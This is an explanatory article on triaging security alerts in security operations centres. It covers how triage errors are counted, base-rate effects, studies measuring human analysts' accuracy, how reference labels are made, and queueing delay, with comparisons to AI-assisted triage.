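# Human-only and AI-assisted triage of security alerts: accuracy, missed attacks and verification

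## What alert triage is and how its errors are counted

A security operations centre (SOC) is the team that monitors an organisation's computer systems for attacks and responds to them. Some organisations run their own SOC, while others hire a provider that monitors many customers at once. Most of the work starts with an alert, a notice from a detection tool that some activity matched a suspicious pattern. Alert triage is the first decision on that alert, whether to close it as harmless or escalate it for deeper investigation.

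The number of alerts makes triage hard. In *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?*, Yang, Chen and colleagues analysed four years of alerts from the security operations centre (SOC) of the National Center for Supercomputing Applications, a research computing centre in Illinois. Its network monitor alone raised between 24,000 and 134,000 alerts a day, for a team of nine. Security teams have long used software to reduce the number of alerts they review, and language models, the technology behind chatbots, can now rank, investigate and close alerts. Anyone who runs such a system needs to know how many alerts about real attacks it closes by mistake and how many about harmless activity it passes to people.

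### One alert, from rule to decision

Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic (2022), in *99% False Positives*, interviewed 21 practitioners from seven SOCs. One described a customer whose every sale raises an alert for SQL injection because it sells drop tables, probably the kind with a fold-down side. "Drop table" is also the command that deletes a table of data in SQL, the language of most databases, and an attacker may type it into a web form in the hope that the site's database will run it.

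That alert starts in a detection tool, which compares network traffic with signatures (short descriptions of known attack patterns) and raises an alert when it finds a match. The alert then goes to the SIEM (security information and event management) system, which collects an organisation's logs and makes them searchable. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Implementing SIEM and SOAR platforms* (2025), a government guide for executives, lists devices, applications, operating systems and cloud services among the sources of those logs.

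A first-tier analyst picks up the alert. *'Give Me Structure'* (Kersten, Mulders and colleagues, 2023) describes first-tier analysts as typically junior staff who decide which alerts go to the more experienced second and third tiers. It lists four kinds of information that analysts consult, drawn from earlier research. For the table sale, the analyst would check whether the signature is relevant (is there a database behind this web shop?), whether other alerts surround this one, how the shop's server was behaving around that time, and whether there is any sign of a real attack, such as a command that ran. The analyst finds an ordinary order and closes the alert. The SOC cannot switch off the signature, because the same two words in another request could be an attack, so the alert comes back with the next sale.

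The table sale is a benign trigger because the rule matched correctly but the activity was legitimate. Practitioners in the interviews distinguished this from a false alarm, where the tool raises an alert without any security-related event. The drop-table signature is crude enough that its alert could arguably count as either. A clearer example from the interviews is a signature that always correctly detects outdated versions of Java, which many companies keep running anyway. A better rule can eliminate a false alarm, but recognising a benign trigger takes knowledge of the organisation that the alert does not contain, whether a person or software does the triage. One interviewee put the share of false positives at 99%, but Alahmadi and colleagues concluded that most of these were benign triggers, so the figure is a poor measure of how well the tools work.

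Yang and colleagues analyzed 14.4 million alerts from December 2020 to July 2022. They attributed at least 48.9% to benign triggers, such as penetration tests by outside firms working with the SOC. Another 27.4% came from failed attacks and 0.01% from successful ones. They could not explain the remaining 23.7%. The data cover only network alerts from one site with an unusually open network, so the proportions will differ at other SOCs.

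Before it measures anything, a SOC has to decide whether failed attacks count towards the base rate, which is the share of incoming alerts that are attack-related. The base rate at this site was 0.01% counting only successful attacks, and above 27% counting failed attempts too.

### Four ways to divide the work between people and AI

A language model is a program trained on a very large body of text to predict how a text continues. Given an alert and an instruction, it can write a summary, a log query or a verdict. An agent is a language model that can call tools, such as log searches, and choose its next step from the results, whereas older automation follows a fixed procedure. A surrounding program runs each search and adds the results to the model's input, and this repeats until the model produces a verdict. The verdict can be confident even when the retrieved records do not support it.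 The agents in *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues, 2026) had a fairly typical set of tools. They could retrieve alerts by rule, machine and time, follow an IP address or user name through the records, count alerts over a period, and look for spikes and rare combinations.

SOCs can put this technology to work in quite different places:

| Arrangement | What the AI does | Who closes an alert | How triage can lose an attack |
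|---|---|---|---|
| People alone | Nothing | An analyst | The analyst misjudges the alert or never opens it |
| AI orders the queue | Scores or groups alerts | An analyst | The alert ranks low and nobody opens it |
| AI investigates and recommends | Searches the logs and proposes a verdict | An analyst, with the proposal in view | The analyst accepts a wrong proposal |
| AI closes alerts itself | Searches the logs and decides | The system | The system closes the alert and nobody looks |

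Triage by "people alone" still involves plenty of automation. Since 2020, the supercomputing centre's SOC has used a router that blocks suspicious addresses without human involvement. Tsegai and colleagues cite NoDoze and DeepCASE as examples of systems that sort alerts for people. NoDoze scores alerts against historical context, and DeepCASE clusters related events so that an operator can review them together. Such systems don't close alerts, so their failures show up as delays and as alerts that nobody opens, which have to be measured separately.

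The difference between a recommendation and automatic closure is less firm than the table suggests. If an analyst accepts every proposal without checking, alerts are in effect closed automatically, even though the records show a person's name on each closure. SOC staff worry about this. For *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks*, Thurner, Jost and colleagues (2026) interviewed 25 practitioners from 17 organisations, all with some experience of language models. Most valued the models for repetitive work such as writing reports, but a majority rejected them for core decisions such as detection and incident analysis. As they delegated more, their concern moved from false positives to attacks missed through over-reliance, which means accepting an automated verdict without the checking that would have exposed its error. The interviews ran from January 2025 to April 2026, so the participants were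 judging quite different generations of models.

Vendors already filter alerts automatically at scale. The security company Arctic Wolf said its platform filtered 10% of alerts, or more than 860,000, according to the trade outlet SC Media. This figure measures work saved and doesn't show how many attacks were among the filtered alerts.

### Counting the decisions

Suppose 10,000 alerts arrive and 100 of them are attack-related, a base rate of 1%. The triager, human or machine, escalates 90 of the 100 attack-related alerts and also, by mistake, 5% of the 9,900 harmless ones. Every alert then falls into one of four cells:

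| | Escalated | Closed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack-related | 90 (true positives, TP) | 10 (false negatives, FN) | 100 |
| Harmless | 495 (false positives, FP) | 9,405 (true negatives, TN) | 9,900 |
| Total | 585 | 9,415 | 10,000 |

The usual measures are ratios of these cells. The last column gives the score of a triager that closes all 10,000 alerts unread.

| Measure | Formula | Worked example | Closing everything |
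|---|---|---|---|
| Recall: share of attack-related alerts escalated | TP / (TP + FN) | 90% | 0% |
| Miss rate: share of attack-related alerts closed | FN / (TP + FN) | 10% | 100% |
| Precision: share of escalated alerts that are attack-related | TP / (TP + FP) | 15.4% | undefined |
| Closure reliability: share of closed alerts that are harmless | TN / (TN + FN) | 99.89% | 99% |
| Investigation load: share of all alerts sent to an analyst | (TP + FP) / all | 5.85% | 0% |
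| Accuracy: share of all decisions that are right | (TP + TN) / all | 94.95% | 99% |

Harmless alerts outnumber attack-related ones 99 to 1, so accuracy depends almost entirely on how the triager handles harmless alerts. The triager that dismisses every alert unread therefore scores four points higher on accuracy than the triager that catches nine attacks in ten. Investigation load is also misleading on its own because, as Tsegai and colleagues note, a system that dismisses everything has a load of zero.

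Closure reliability is also easy to misread. The worked example's 99.89% looks high, but closing every alert would give 99%. If recall fell from 90% to 50%, leaving 50 attack-related alerts in the closed pile, closure reliability would still be 99.47%. A plain count is easier to judge. In the worked example, about one in 940 closed alerts is attack-related, compared with one in 100 incoming alerts.

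The phrase "false positive rate" has two meanings. In the research literature, for instance in *A Survey on Security Metrics* (2016), it means the share of harmless cases that set off an alarm, which is 5% in the example. Analysts who complain that 99% of alarms are false positives mean the share of alarms that turn out to be harmless. This share is one minus precision, or 84.6% in the example. Both rates count the same 495 alerts. Many studies also report F1, which combines precision and recall into one score, 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN), and is 0.26 in the example. F1 weights precision and recall equally and ignores correct closures.

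All of these measures count alerts, and an attack may raise one alert or a thousand. The three successful attacks that Yang and colleagues could match to alerts between December 2020 and July 2022 raised 12 alerts, 1,101 alerts and 1 alert. A triager that escalated every alert from the largest incident and closed the other 13 would have had a recall of 98.8% while missing two of the three attacks. Recall is therefore worth counting per attack as well as per alert wherever the records allow it. Even per-attack recall covers only attacks that set off a detection tool. Of 11 successful attacks at the centre between 2018 and 2022, four could not have been detected from the network alerts.

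### The base-rate argument

Precision in the worked example is low although the triager makes few mistakes on either kind of alert. In 2000 Axelsson, in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, explained why, for the detection tools that produce alerts in the first place. He imagined a small installation with a few tens of workstations that writes 1,000,000 audit records a day and suffers two intrusions, each of which touches ten records. The chance that a random record belongs to an intrusion is then 20 in a million. With I for intrusion and A for alarm, Bayes' theorem gives the chance that an alarm is real:

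P(I | A) = P(I) · P(A | I) / [P(I) · P(A | I) + P(not I) · P(A | not I)]

P(A | I) is the detector's recall and P(A | not I) its false-alarm rate. If a detector catches every intrusion and raises a false alarm on only one harmless record in 100,000, just 66% of its alarms are real. If its recall falls to 70%, that share drops only to 58%. But if the false-alarm rate rises to one in 1,000, the share falls to about 2%, even with perfect recall. Harmless records are so numerous that the second term of the denominator far outweighs the first, and Axelsson concluded that the false-alarm rate is what limits a detector's usefulness.

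He called his probabilities subjective, and he treated detection as a yes-or-no decision about one kind of intrusion. The structure of his argument does not depend on the exact figures. Erbacher (2022) revisited the argument in *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* and found the fallacy still in effect, with little clear understanding of how low a "low" false-alarm rate has to be.

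Triage is a second test on what the detector lets through. The share of real alarms that comes out of Axelsson's formula is the base rate that goes into the triage queue, and there the same formula applies again. Here is the triager from the worked example, with 90% recall and 5% of harmless alerts escalated, on queues with three different base rates:

| Queue | Base rate | Precision | Closure reliability |
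|---|---|---|---|
| The test sample of Tsegai and colleagues (225 attack-related alerts in 1,247) | 18% | 80% | 97.7% |
| The worked example | 1% | 15.4% | 99.89% |
| One attack-related alert in 10,000, as at the supercomputing centre if only successful attacks count | 0.01% | 0.18% | 99.999% |

A precision figure from a test set is a poor guide to precision in a SOC with a different base rate. Recall and the share of harmless alerts escalated are more likely to hold, but they may change if the other SOC's alerts are harder to judge. Closure reliability rises as attacks become rarer, whereas precision falls. Axelsson also noticed this and described it as the base-rate fallacy in reverse: when intrusions are rare enough, the absence of an alarm is almost always correct, however bad the detector. If one alert in 10,000 is attack-related, closing every alert unread is correct 99.99% of the time.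 A buyer therefore needs to know the base rate to judge a vendor's claim of 99.9% correct closures.

### Why the two errors differ

A false escalation wastes an analyst's time. If each takes ten minutes to review, the 495 in the example take 82.5 hours. The error ends when the analyst finds nothing and closes the alert. Tsegai and colleagues write that a wrongly closed alert, however, may get no further review, and the attack behind it continues undetected.

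False escalations are also easier for the SOC to detect than missed attacks. Analysts investigate all 585 escalated alerts, so the SOC can calculate precision from their ordinary work. The ten missed attacks are among the 9,415 closed alerts, and the SOC can't estimate recall or closure reliability without reopening some of those. Analysts also complain about false escalations because they see them every day. A SOC that adjusts its triage only in response to the feedback it already gets will tend to close more alerts.

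Escalating nearly everything doesn't solve the problem, because false escalations can lead to missed attacks later. Axelsson expected that a security officer would learn to ignore all alarms if few were real. He relied on studies of power stations and other industrial plants because nobody had run the experiment in computer security. The 2013 breach of the American retailer Target is consistent with his expectation. According to Alahmadi and colleagues, a newly installed tool detected the attackers' malware and the company's SOC in Bangalore escalated the alarm to Minneapolis, where the team ignored it. A tally of first-tier decisions would count that alarm as a correct escalation. Target's staff had also turned off the tool's ability to delete the malicious file automatically, which is common in SOCs that see too many false positives to trust software with a disruptive action.

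## Measuring the accuracy of human-only triage

To judge an AI system, a SOC needs to know how accurately its own analysts triage alerts. Its records show how many escalations were false alarms, but not how many of the closed alerts were real attacks.

The "99% false positives" in the title of the interview study by Alahmadi and colleagues describes the alarms that tools send to analysts, not how analysts handle them, so it can't fill this gap. If one alarm in a hundred is real, the figure is 99% whether an analyst escalates only that alarm, which is correct, or closes all hundred and misses the only attack. The interviews recorded what practitioners think of their alarms but did not test their verdicts.

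To measure the analysts, someone has to know the right answers. There are four ways to get them:

| Method | Source of the right answer | What it cannot see |
|---|---|---|
| Re-judging past tickets | A second look at old alerts, with the SOC's later records | Attacks that the SOC never recognised, and the conditions of the original shift |
| Laboratory task | The people who designed the alerts | Performance on a familiar network, over whole shifts, with very rare attacks |
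| Injecting known attacks into the queue | The script of the attack | Kinds of attack that nobody thought to inject |
| Review after a breach | The investigation of the breach | Attacks that nobody discovered, and the number of similar alerts that were harmless |

### Re-judging past tickets

*Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms* (Moosmann, Pekaric and Apruzzese, 2026) tested 12 full-time analysts at a SOC in the German-speaking countries on six cases from the SOC's own records. The cases were several weeks old, so that the analysts would not remember them. The analysts had 30 minutes, their usual tools and no AI. Two of the cases were real threats: a machine that tried to contact an attacker's server, and a malicious script that security software had quarantined. The researchers listed the other four as harmless, including a scheduled vulnerability scan.

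The analysts were right in 60 of 72 instances (83%), including 19 of the 24 that involved the two real cases. Three analysts mistook the first real case for a false alarm. On the second, one analyst was wrong and another gave no answer.

The analysts were much worse at explaining their decisions than at making them. Only 22 of the 60 correct decisions came with a correct explanation. Eleven analysts recognised that some outbound traffic from developers' machines was harmless, but only one could correctly explain why. Moosmann and colleagues suspect that intuition and experience drove many of the decisions, although they acknowledge that some analysts may have known the reason and explained it poorly. This is a reason for caution when using the results as a baseline, since an analyst who closes an alert because it "feels normal" may also dismiss an attack that looks the same.

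In *A Security Alert Investigation Tool Supporting Tier 1 Analysts*, Kersten, Darré and colleagues (2024) had four practitioners each judge ten alerts while thinking aloud. According to Moosmann and colleagues, 36 of the 40 answers were correct, and three of the four errors were on alerts that deserved attention.

Analysts in exercises like these work under different conditions from those of the original decision. Moosmann and colleagues' analysts knew they were in a study, had about five minutes per case and could not ask a colleague. The answer key also came from the SOC's own documentation, so an analyst who spotted an attack that the SOC had originally missed would have been marked wrong.

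### Laboratory tasks

In a laboratory experiment, researchers decide which alerts are real and can change one condition at a time. Layman and Roden (2023) changed the share of false alarms in *A Controlled Experiment on the Impact of Intrusion Detection False Alarm Rate*. They recruited 52 people through computing mailing lists, a university's IT security office and two security courses, and excluded one who failed an attention check.

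Each participant played a junior analyst and judged 50 simulated "impossible travel" alerts, in which one account logs in from two cities, such as Seattle and Moscow, too quickly for anyone to have travelled between them. A playbook explained the innocent causes, such as a phone that connects through its home country or a virtual private network (VPN) that makes a user appear to be somewhere else. False alarms made up 25 of the 50 alerts (50%) in one group and 43 of the 50 (86%) in the other. Participants didn't know these proportions and received no feedback.

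| | 50% false alarms | 86% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Recall, median | 0.83 | 0.86 |
| Recall, mean | 0.78 | 0.69 |
| Precision, median | 0.80 | 0.33 |
| All decisions correct, mean | 75% | 76% |
| Time for the whole task, median | 13.4 minutes | 18.8 minutes |

The differences in precision and time were statistically significant, but the difference in recall was not. This is weak evidence that recall does not fall when false alarms increase, because the second group's mean recall was nine percentage points lower and each person in that group had only seven real alarms, so a single miss lowered a person's recall by 14 points.

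The changed base rate would by itself produce most of the drop in precision. The first group's medians roughly describe a person who escalates 83% of real alarms and 21% of false ones. Given seven real alarms and 43 false ones, the same person would escalate 5.8 real alarms and 8.9 false ones, for a precision of 0.39. Layman and Roden suggest that the second group escalated more false alarms, and one participant described doing so to avoid missing a threat. But the mean scores imply that the second group escalated a smaller share of the false alarms it saw, about 23% compared with 28% for the first group. The second group did spend longer on each alert, 21.4 seconds compared with 15.6.

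Testing everyone on the same alarms gives a cleaner measure of how earlier exposure to false alarms affects people's accuracy. Dutt and colleagues did this in a 2012 experiment that Layman and Roden describe. One group trained on alarms of which 52% were real, and another on alarms of which 12% were real. Both groups then judged a set in which 32% were real. The group trained on the higher share caught more of the threats and raised fewer false alarms, so practice on a queue with few attacks may leave analysts worse at recognising attacks.

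Attacks in a real queue are usually much rarer than 12%. *Hacking The Human* (Sawyer and Hancock, 2018) tested how well people detect malicious emails as these become rare. Layman and Roden report that detection declined logarithmically, so each halving of the share of malicious emails reduced accuracy by about the same amount. They add that the effect appeared only when 99% of the cases were harmless. Sorting email isn't SOC triage, but a queue with a base rate of 1% is in the range where that experiment found a decline, and Layman and Roden's groups were far outside it.

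### Injecting known attacks

Injection puts an attack into the traffic that a SOC monitors, so that the SOC's own tools raise the alerts. In *SAIBERSOC*, Rosso, Campobasso and colleagues (2020) describe a tool they built for this. They compare the approach to LIGO's use of artificial events to check its detection of gravitational waves. The tool can inject attacks into a working SOC as a routine check, but their experiment used recorded traffic and students.

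The 124 master's students worked in 63 groups as first-tier analysts for 50 minutes, on a copy of a SOC that monitors a university department. Rosso and colleagues injected two attacks. One imitated Mirai, malware that takes over devices with weak passwords, and raised several high-priority alerts. The other broke into an Exim mail server and raised only one. Some groups worked with the default detection rules. For the others, the researchers switched off 2,753 rules for things the university doesn't monitor, such as chat software. Neither attack triggered any of those rules, so the groups without them had fewer irrelevant alerts to look through.

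Of the 32 groups with the default rules, 10 reported the Mirai attack and 9 reported the Exim attack. Of the 31 groups with fewer rules, 12 reported Mirai and 17 reported Exim. The difference for Mirai could be due to chance, but the difference for Exim is statistically significant. The share of groups that found the one relevant Exim alert rose from 28% to 55% when the irrelevant alerts were removed. Of the groups with fewer rules, 29% found neither attack, although the instructors had told everyone to expect at least one.

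These percentages aren't comparable with recall in the impossible-travel experiment, where every participant judged every alert. A student group could miss an attack by misjudging its alert or by never getting to it, and the results don't separate the two. Rosso and colleagues suspect that the groups with the default rules had too many alerts or spent too long on each. A SOC that measures its analysts this way should therefore log which alerts they open. A report also counted only if it gave the attacker's and the victim's network addresses exactly, so a few reports with typing errors were scored as misses.

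Kersten and colleagues used the same tool with ten newly hired first-tier analysts at a commercial SOC in Eindhoven, all interns from a university security programme. The researchers mixed 22 alerts from injected attacks with 178 from a customer's network, and each analyst judged 80 of the 200 alerts in a near copy of the SOC's normal environment. Five analysts followed a structured process of 13 checks, which starts with questions such as how specific the signature is and ends with signs that an attack succeeded, but they decided the verdict themselves. The other five worked as the SOC's junior analysts always had.

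Analysts working without the process escalated 29 of the 44 alerts that deserved it (66%), while those working with it escalated 39 of 44 (89%). On harmless alerts, each group was right 53 times out of 56. Results varied widely among the five analysts without the process. One caught eight of the nine alerts that deserved escalation, and another caught three of eight.

Kersten and colleagues report that analysts using the process were 2.5 times more likely to make an accurate assessment. That figure matches a ratio of odds (92 right to 8 wrong, compared with 82 to 18). The share of correct answers rose from 82% to 92%. However, attack-related alerts were common among the alerts counted in these results. In a queue of 10,000 alerts, 1% of them attack-related, the same error rates would give an accuracy of 94.4% without the process and 94.6% with it, even though the number of missed attack-related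 alerts would fall from 34 to 11.

Some of the benefit may not come from the process itself. The first five analysts hired got the process and the next five did not, so the groups were not randomly assigned. The first five also had extra training and filled in a worksheet for every alert. Only 50 of the 200 alerts had a reference label. On the other 150, the group with the process made 25 escalations and the group without it made 15, and nobody knows which of those were right.

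### Reviews after breaches

After a breach, investigators can find out which alerts the attack raised and how people responded. In March 2023 the desktop app of 3CX, a maker of internet phone software with 600,000 business customers, turned out to contain malware. It was a supply chain attack, in which attackers tamper with a supplier's product to reach its customers. The security company SentinelOne began to see a spike in detections of the app on 22 March, according to its account in IT Supply Chain's *SmoothOperator*. The same day, a customer asked on 3CX's forum whether other people's security products were flagging it too. Goodin (2023), in *3CX knew its app was flagged as malicious but took no action*, used that thread to show that 3CX's support team knew about the detections and did nothing for a week.

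Vumetric's *3CX thought supply chain attack was a false positive* (2023) quotes an email to The Register in which 3CX's chief executive, Nick Galea, said his staff had not ignored the alert. He said they ran the app through VirusTotal, a service that scans files with many antivirus products, and took the alert for a false positive when it found nothing. "It's not unusual for VoIP apps," he wrote, referring to apps for internet phone calls. A second check a few days later gave the same result. The company understood the extent of the breach only when CrowdStrike, another security firm, sent the details. By then the damage may have gone beyond infected machines, as NCSC's *3CX Supply Chain Compromise*, an Irish government advisory, mentions reports that the attackers had begun to work by hand in some cases.

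SentinelOne's product had flagged the app because of its behaviour. Antivirus scans rely heavily on recognising known malware, so a clean scan is weak evidence against a new attack, and repeating the scan adds little. Past false alarms on similar apps made a harmless explanation seem likely from the start.

A case like this can show how people come to dismiss a real alert, but it can't provide a miss rate. Calculating one would require knowing how many customers' SOCs received the alert, how many closed it, and how many similar alerts about phone apps were false. 3CX was also judging a complaint about its own product, unlike an analyst working through a queue of alerts. Finally, reviewers know that the alert was real, so a closure that was reasonable on the evidence available on 22 March can look careless in April.

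### Making reference labels

Every score depends on the reference labels, the answers treated as correct. When a test contains few attack-related alerts, one wrong label can change the result greatly. One of Moosmann and colleagues' six cases was a large volume of traffic from a routine Windows connectivity check. They list it as a false positive, and they marked nine of the 12 analysts correct for agreeing. In a footnote, however, they state that the machine should never have produced this traffic and call it a true alarm. If the footnote is right, the analysts' overall score falls from 83% to 75%, and their recall from 79% to 61%.

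Labels that researchers write themselves can also be doubtful. *Cry Wolf* (Roden and Layman, 2020) re-examined the alerts from the impossible-travel experiment. Only 16% of one group answered the hardest alert correctly, and on at least one alert, weak participants were right more often than strong ones. Two of the alerts that were too hard were labelled "false alarm" but described trips within Europe that were nearly impossible in the time given. Many real SOCs would want their analysts to escalate those alerts.

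Better labels take two independent reviewers and a third for disputes. In practice this works as follows:

1. Before anyone looks at the sample, write down what counts as attack-related, including whether failed attacks do.
2. Remove the original verdict, the analyst's name and any AI output from each alert.
3. Have both reviewers judge every alert separately, with the same records. They answer "attack-related", "harmless" or "can't tell", and cite the record that decided it.
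4. Calculate how far they agree before they talk to each other.
5. Give the disputed alerts to the third reviewer, with both sets of reasons but without names. If some alerts remain undecidable, report recall twice, once with those alerts as attacks and once without them.

Measuring accuracy is difficult because it takes a lot of expert time. Kersten and colleagues had a single second-tier analyst label 50 alerts, because labelling all 200 would have kept the analyst away from the SOC for too long. Moosmann and colleagues had three people grade the analysts' explanations and report that the graders agreed on 82% of the grades before discussion.

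A raw percentage like that is hard to interpret, because reviewers will often agree by chance. Suppose two reviewers each close 90% of alerts and escalate 10%. If they decided at random, both would close an alert 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of the time and both would escalate it 0.1 × 0.1 = 1% of the time, so they would agree on 82% of alerts without having read any. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

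It is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. If the two reviewers agree on 92% of alerts, kappa is (0.92 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.56. Here is what that means for 1,000 alerts:

| | Second reviewer escalates | Second reviewer closes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First reviewer escalates | 60 | 40 | 100 |
| First reviewer closes | 40 | 860 | 900 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

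Of the 100 alerts that the first reviewer would escalate, the second would close 40. The reviewers disagree most about the alerts that determine recall, but raw agreement obscures this because it includes the 860 easy alerts that both would close. Raw agreement becomes more misleading as attacks become rarer. If each reviewer escalates only ten alerts in 1,000 and six of those are the same, raw agreement is 99.2%, but kappa is only 0.60.

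Kappa can't detect an error that both reviewers make. Two analysts from the same SOC may share a wrong idea of what is normal on its network and so agree on a wrong verdict. An outside reviewer helps, as do records that the original analyst didn't have, such as a later incident report.

### Experienced analysts on live queues

None of these experiments measured how often experienced analysts wrongly close alerts in their ordinary work. Most participants were students or new hires, and the working analysts in Moosmann and colleagues' exercise had only two real attacks to find. Their literature search, which they last checked in February 2026, found 55 papers with user studies. Of these, 34 relied on interviews and only seven on field exercises, which may explain why data on analysts' everyday errors are scarce.

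It isn't clear whether the existing figures overstate or understate analysts' accuracy at work. Attack-related alerts made up a third of Moosmann and colleagues' cases, 44% of the alerts that Kersten and colleagues scored, and at least 14% of those in the impossible-travel experiment. Analysts at the end of a night shift who see at most one attack per hundred alerts may well miss more. But they know their network, which students in a simulation don't. Layman and Roden cite a 2015 experiment by Ben-Asher and Gonzalez in which knowledge of the specific network improved decisions more than general expertise did.

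When a vendor claims that its system matches human analysts, the buyer should ask which analysts, on which alerts and with what base rate. A SOC that wants its own figure should measure its analysts before it gives them an AI system, or keep a control group that works without one, as Microsoft's phishing trial did. Once every analyst sees the system's verdicts, the SOC can no longer observe how its analysts would have decided alone.

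## Measuring the queue: delay, backlog and unopened alerts

When analysts in an exercise judge every alert, the measured recall does not account for attacks that are missed because nobody opens their alerts. A SOC therefore also needs to know how many alerts its analysts open and how long alerts wait.

### Arrivals, capacity and waiting time

The arrival rate is the number of alerts that enter the queue per hour or day. Handling time is how long an analyst actively works on one alert. Capacity is the number of alerts the team can handle in a period, which is the analyst-hours available for triage divided by the handling time. The backlog is the number of alerts still waiting for a decision. Utilisation is the arrival rate divided by capacity, so a team that can handle 100 alerts a day and receives 90 has a utilisation of 90%.

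Three averages describe delay. For each, the clock starts when the detection tool raises the alert:

| Measure | The clock stops when |
|---|---|
| Time to acknowledge | An analyst takes the alert |
| Time to triage | The analyst closes or escalates it |
| Time to resolve | The team finishes all work on it, including any response to an attack |

An alert that nobody opens has none of these times, so all three averages exclude it. The averages therefore mean little without the "uninvestigated rate", which *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026) defines as the share of incoming alerts on which nobody makes a decision.

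A SOC's systems may not record handling time. Banstola, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *It is Not Yet Another Tool*, describe more than a year of fieldwork in a SOC, where they built an AI assistant with the analysts. Median handling times with the assistant were between 7.6 and 9.9 minutes. For tickets handled without it, no system recorded when an analyst started work, so the SOC had no human-only time for comparison.

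Little's law connects backlog and delay:

L = λW

In Little's law, L = λW, L is the average number of alerts in the queue, λ is the arrival rate, and W is the average time an alert spends in the queue. If 125 alerts arrive per hour and the queue holds 500 on average, the average alert waits four hours for a decision. Each alert adds one to the backlog for as long as it waits, so an hour's arrivals add λ × W alert-hours, which must equal the average backlog. *Experimentation for Different Scheduling Policies on Queues* (2026) notes that the law originally covered periods that begin and end with an empty queue, and that later versions removed this condition.

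The law is useful for checking reported times. A SOC that receives 125 alerts an hour and reports an average time to triage of 30 minutes should have about 63 alerts waiting. If 2,000 are waiting, the reported average probably leaves out the alerts that nobody has opened.

### What happens near capacity

A team that can handle 100 alerts a day and receives 99 seems to have enough people. But alerts arrive irregularly, and an analyst can't save the idle minutes of a quiet hour for a busy one. In the simplest queueing model, one analyst handles alerts that arrive at random and take varying amounts of time. The average time to triage is then the handling time divided by (1 − utilisation). With an average handling time of ten minutes, the model gives:

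| Utilisation | Average time to triage | Average backlog |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 20 minutes | 1 |
| 80% | 50 minutes | 4 |
| 90% | 1 hour 40 minutes | 9 |
| 95% | 3 hours 20 minutes | 19 |
| 99% | 16 hours 40 minutes | 99 |

Raising utilisation from 90% to 99% takes only a tenth more alerts, but makes the delay ten times as long. A larger team has shorter waits at the same utilisation because any free analyst can take the next alert, though its delays also rise steeply once utilisation is close enough to 100%. Bursts of alerts make delays worse. *Predicting Tail-Risk Escalation in IDS Alert Time Series* (2026) attributes overload to the timing of alerts rather than their content, and tries to forecast busy periods so that a SOC can bring in more analysts.

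*Two Can Play That Game* (2018) simulates a SOC in which an average of 1,919 alerts arrive per hour and the analysts can handle 1,920. The queue normally holds 1,175 alerts, which by Little's law means an average wait of about 37 minutes. The analysts spend 80% of their time on alerts and can give the other 20% in an emergency. These figures imply that a burst of 5,000 extra alerts would take about seven months to clear at the normal rate, which leaves spare capacity for only one alert an hour. If the analysts spent all their time on alerts, they could handle 2,400 an hour and clear the burst in about ten and a half hours.

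When utilisation is above 100%, the backlog grows for as long as the overload lasts. *Rethinking Vulnerability Remediation as a Capacity Allocation Problem* (2026) examined a related field, the repair of software security flaws, and found that about 94% of the issues at Apache, a large family of open-source projects, entered queues with an estimated utilisation of at least 100%. Putting urgent work first can protect a small high-priority group in such a queue, but it can't shrink the total backlog or get more work done.

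Unlike a software flaw, which can stay on a list for years, an alert is of little use once the attack is over. An overloaded SOC therefore ends up leaving some alerts unopened. If it deletes old alerts automatically, its backlog may look stable even though some were never opened.

### An overloaded day

In an illustrative example, a SOC receives 3,000 alerts a day, 30 of them attack-related, and each alert takes ten minutes to triage. Triaging them all would take 500 analyst-hours. The SOC's 20 analysts each have seven hours a day for triage, 140 hours in total, so they open 840 alerts (28%).

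If the analysts take alerts in random order, they open about 8.4 of the 30 that matter. With a recall of 79%, the figure from Moosmann and colleagues' exercise, they catch 6.6, or 22% of the 30. Training can't help much, because even analysts who never made a mistake would catch only 28%.

Now suppose an AI system reads all 3,000 alerts with a recall of only 60%. It flags 18 of the 30, nearly three times as many as the analysts catch, although it is clearly the worse judge of any single alert. Those 18 are not yet caught, however, because an analyst still has to review them and may wrongly dismiss some. If the system also flags 5% of the harmless alerts, the review takes about 28 hours, which leaves 112 hours for opening other alerts:

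| Arrangement | Attack-related alerts that an analyst opens | Attack-related alerts caught |
|---|---|---|
| Analysts open alerts in random order | 8.4 of 30 | 6.6 (22%) |
| AI flags alerts, and analysts open only those | 18 of 30 | 14.2 (47%) |
| AI flags alerts, and analysts open those first, then others at random | 20.9 of 30 | 16.5 (55%) |
| No AI, but a severity ranking puts 27 of the 30 among the first 840 | 27 of 30 | 21.3 (71%) |

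The table assumes that analysts judge attack-related alerts equally well whether or not the AI has flagged them. In practice, the AI's verdict may influence analysts, and the alerts the AI misses may also be the hardest for people to judge.

The last row shows that a comparison with random order can overstate the AI's benefit, because most SOCs don't work in random order. If the existing severity ranking puts at least 23 of the 30 attack-related alerts among the first 840, analysts working alone already catch as many as the AI flags. A SOC should compare a new system with the order its analysts use.

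It should also test that order, because a ranking can do worse than random selection. *CT0* (2026), which presents a language model for security data, tested the model on 1.59 million alerts combined into 47,064 groups. With a review limit of about a quarter of the groups, the model's ranking kept only 6.0% of those labelled as attacks. Random selection would have kept about a quarter, and a ranking based only on counts kept 42.4%. The model received only signatures and rough counts, so this result is weak evidence about systems that can search the logs. Ranking by counts is not safe either, because it missed more than half of the attack-labelled groups and would probably place the supercomputing centre's one-alert attack near the bottom of the queue.

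### How many alerts go unopened in practice

Most published figures come from surveys by companies that sell products meant to fix the problem. The most established source that appears independent, the annual survey by the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, doesn't report what share of alerts go unopened. *2026 SANS SOC Survey Insights* (Crowley, 2026) reports answers from 444 security professionals, and a security vendor sponsored it.

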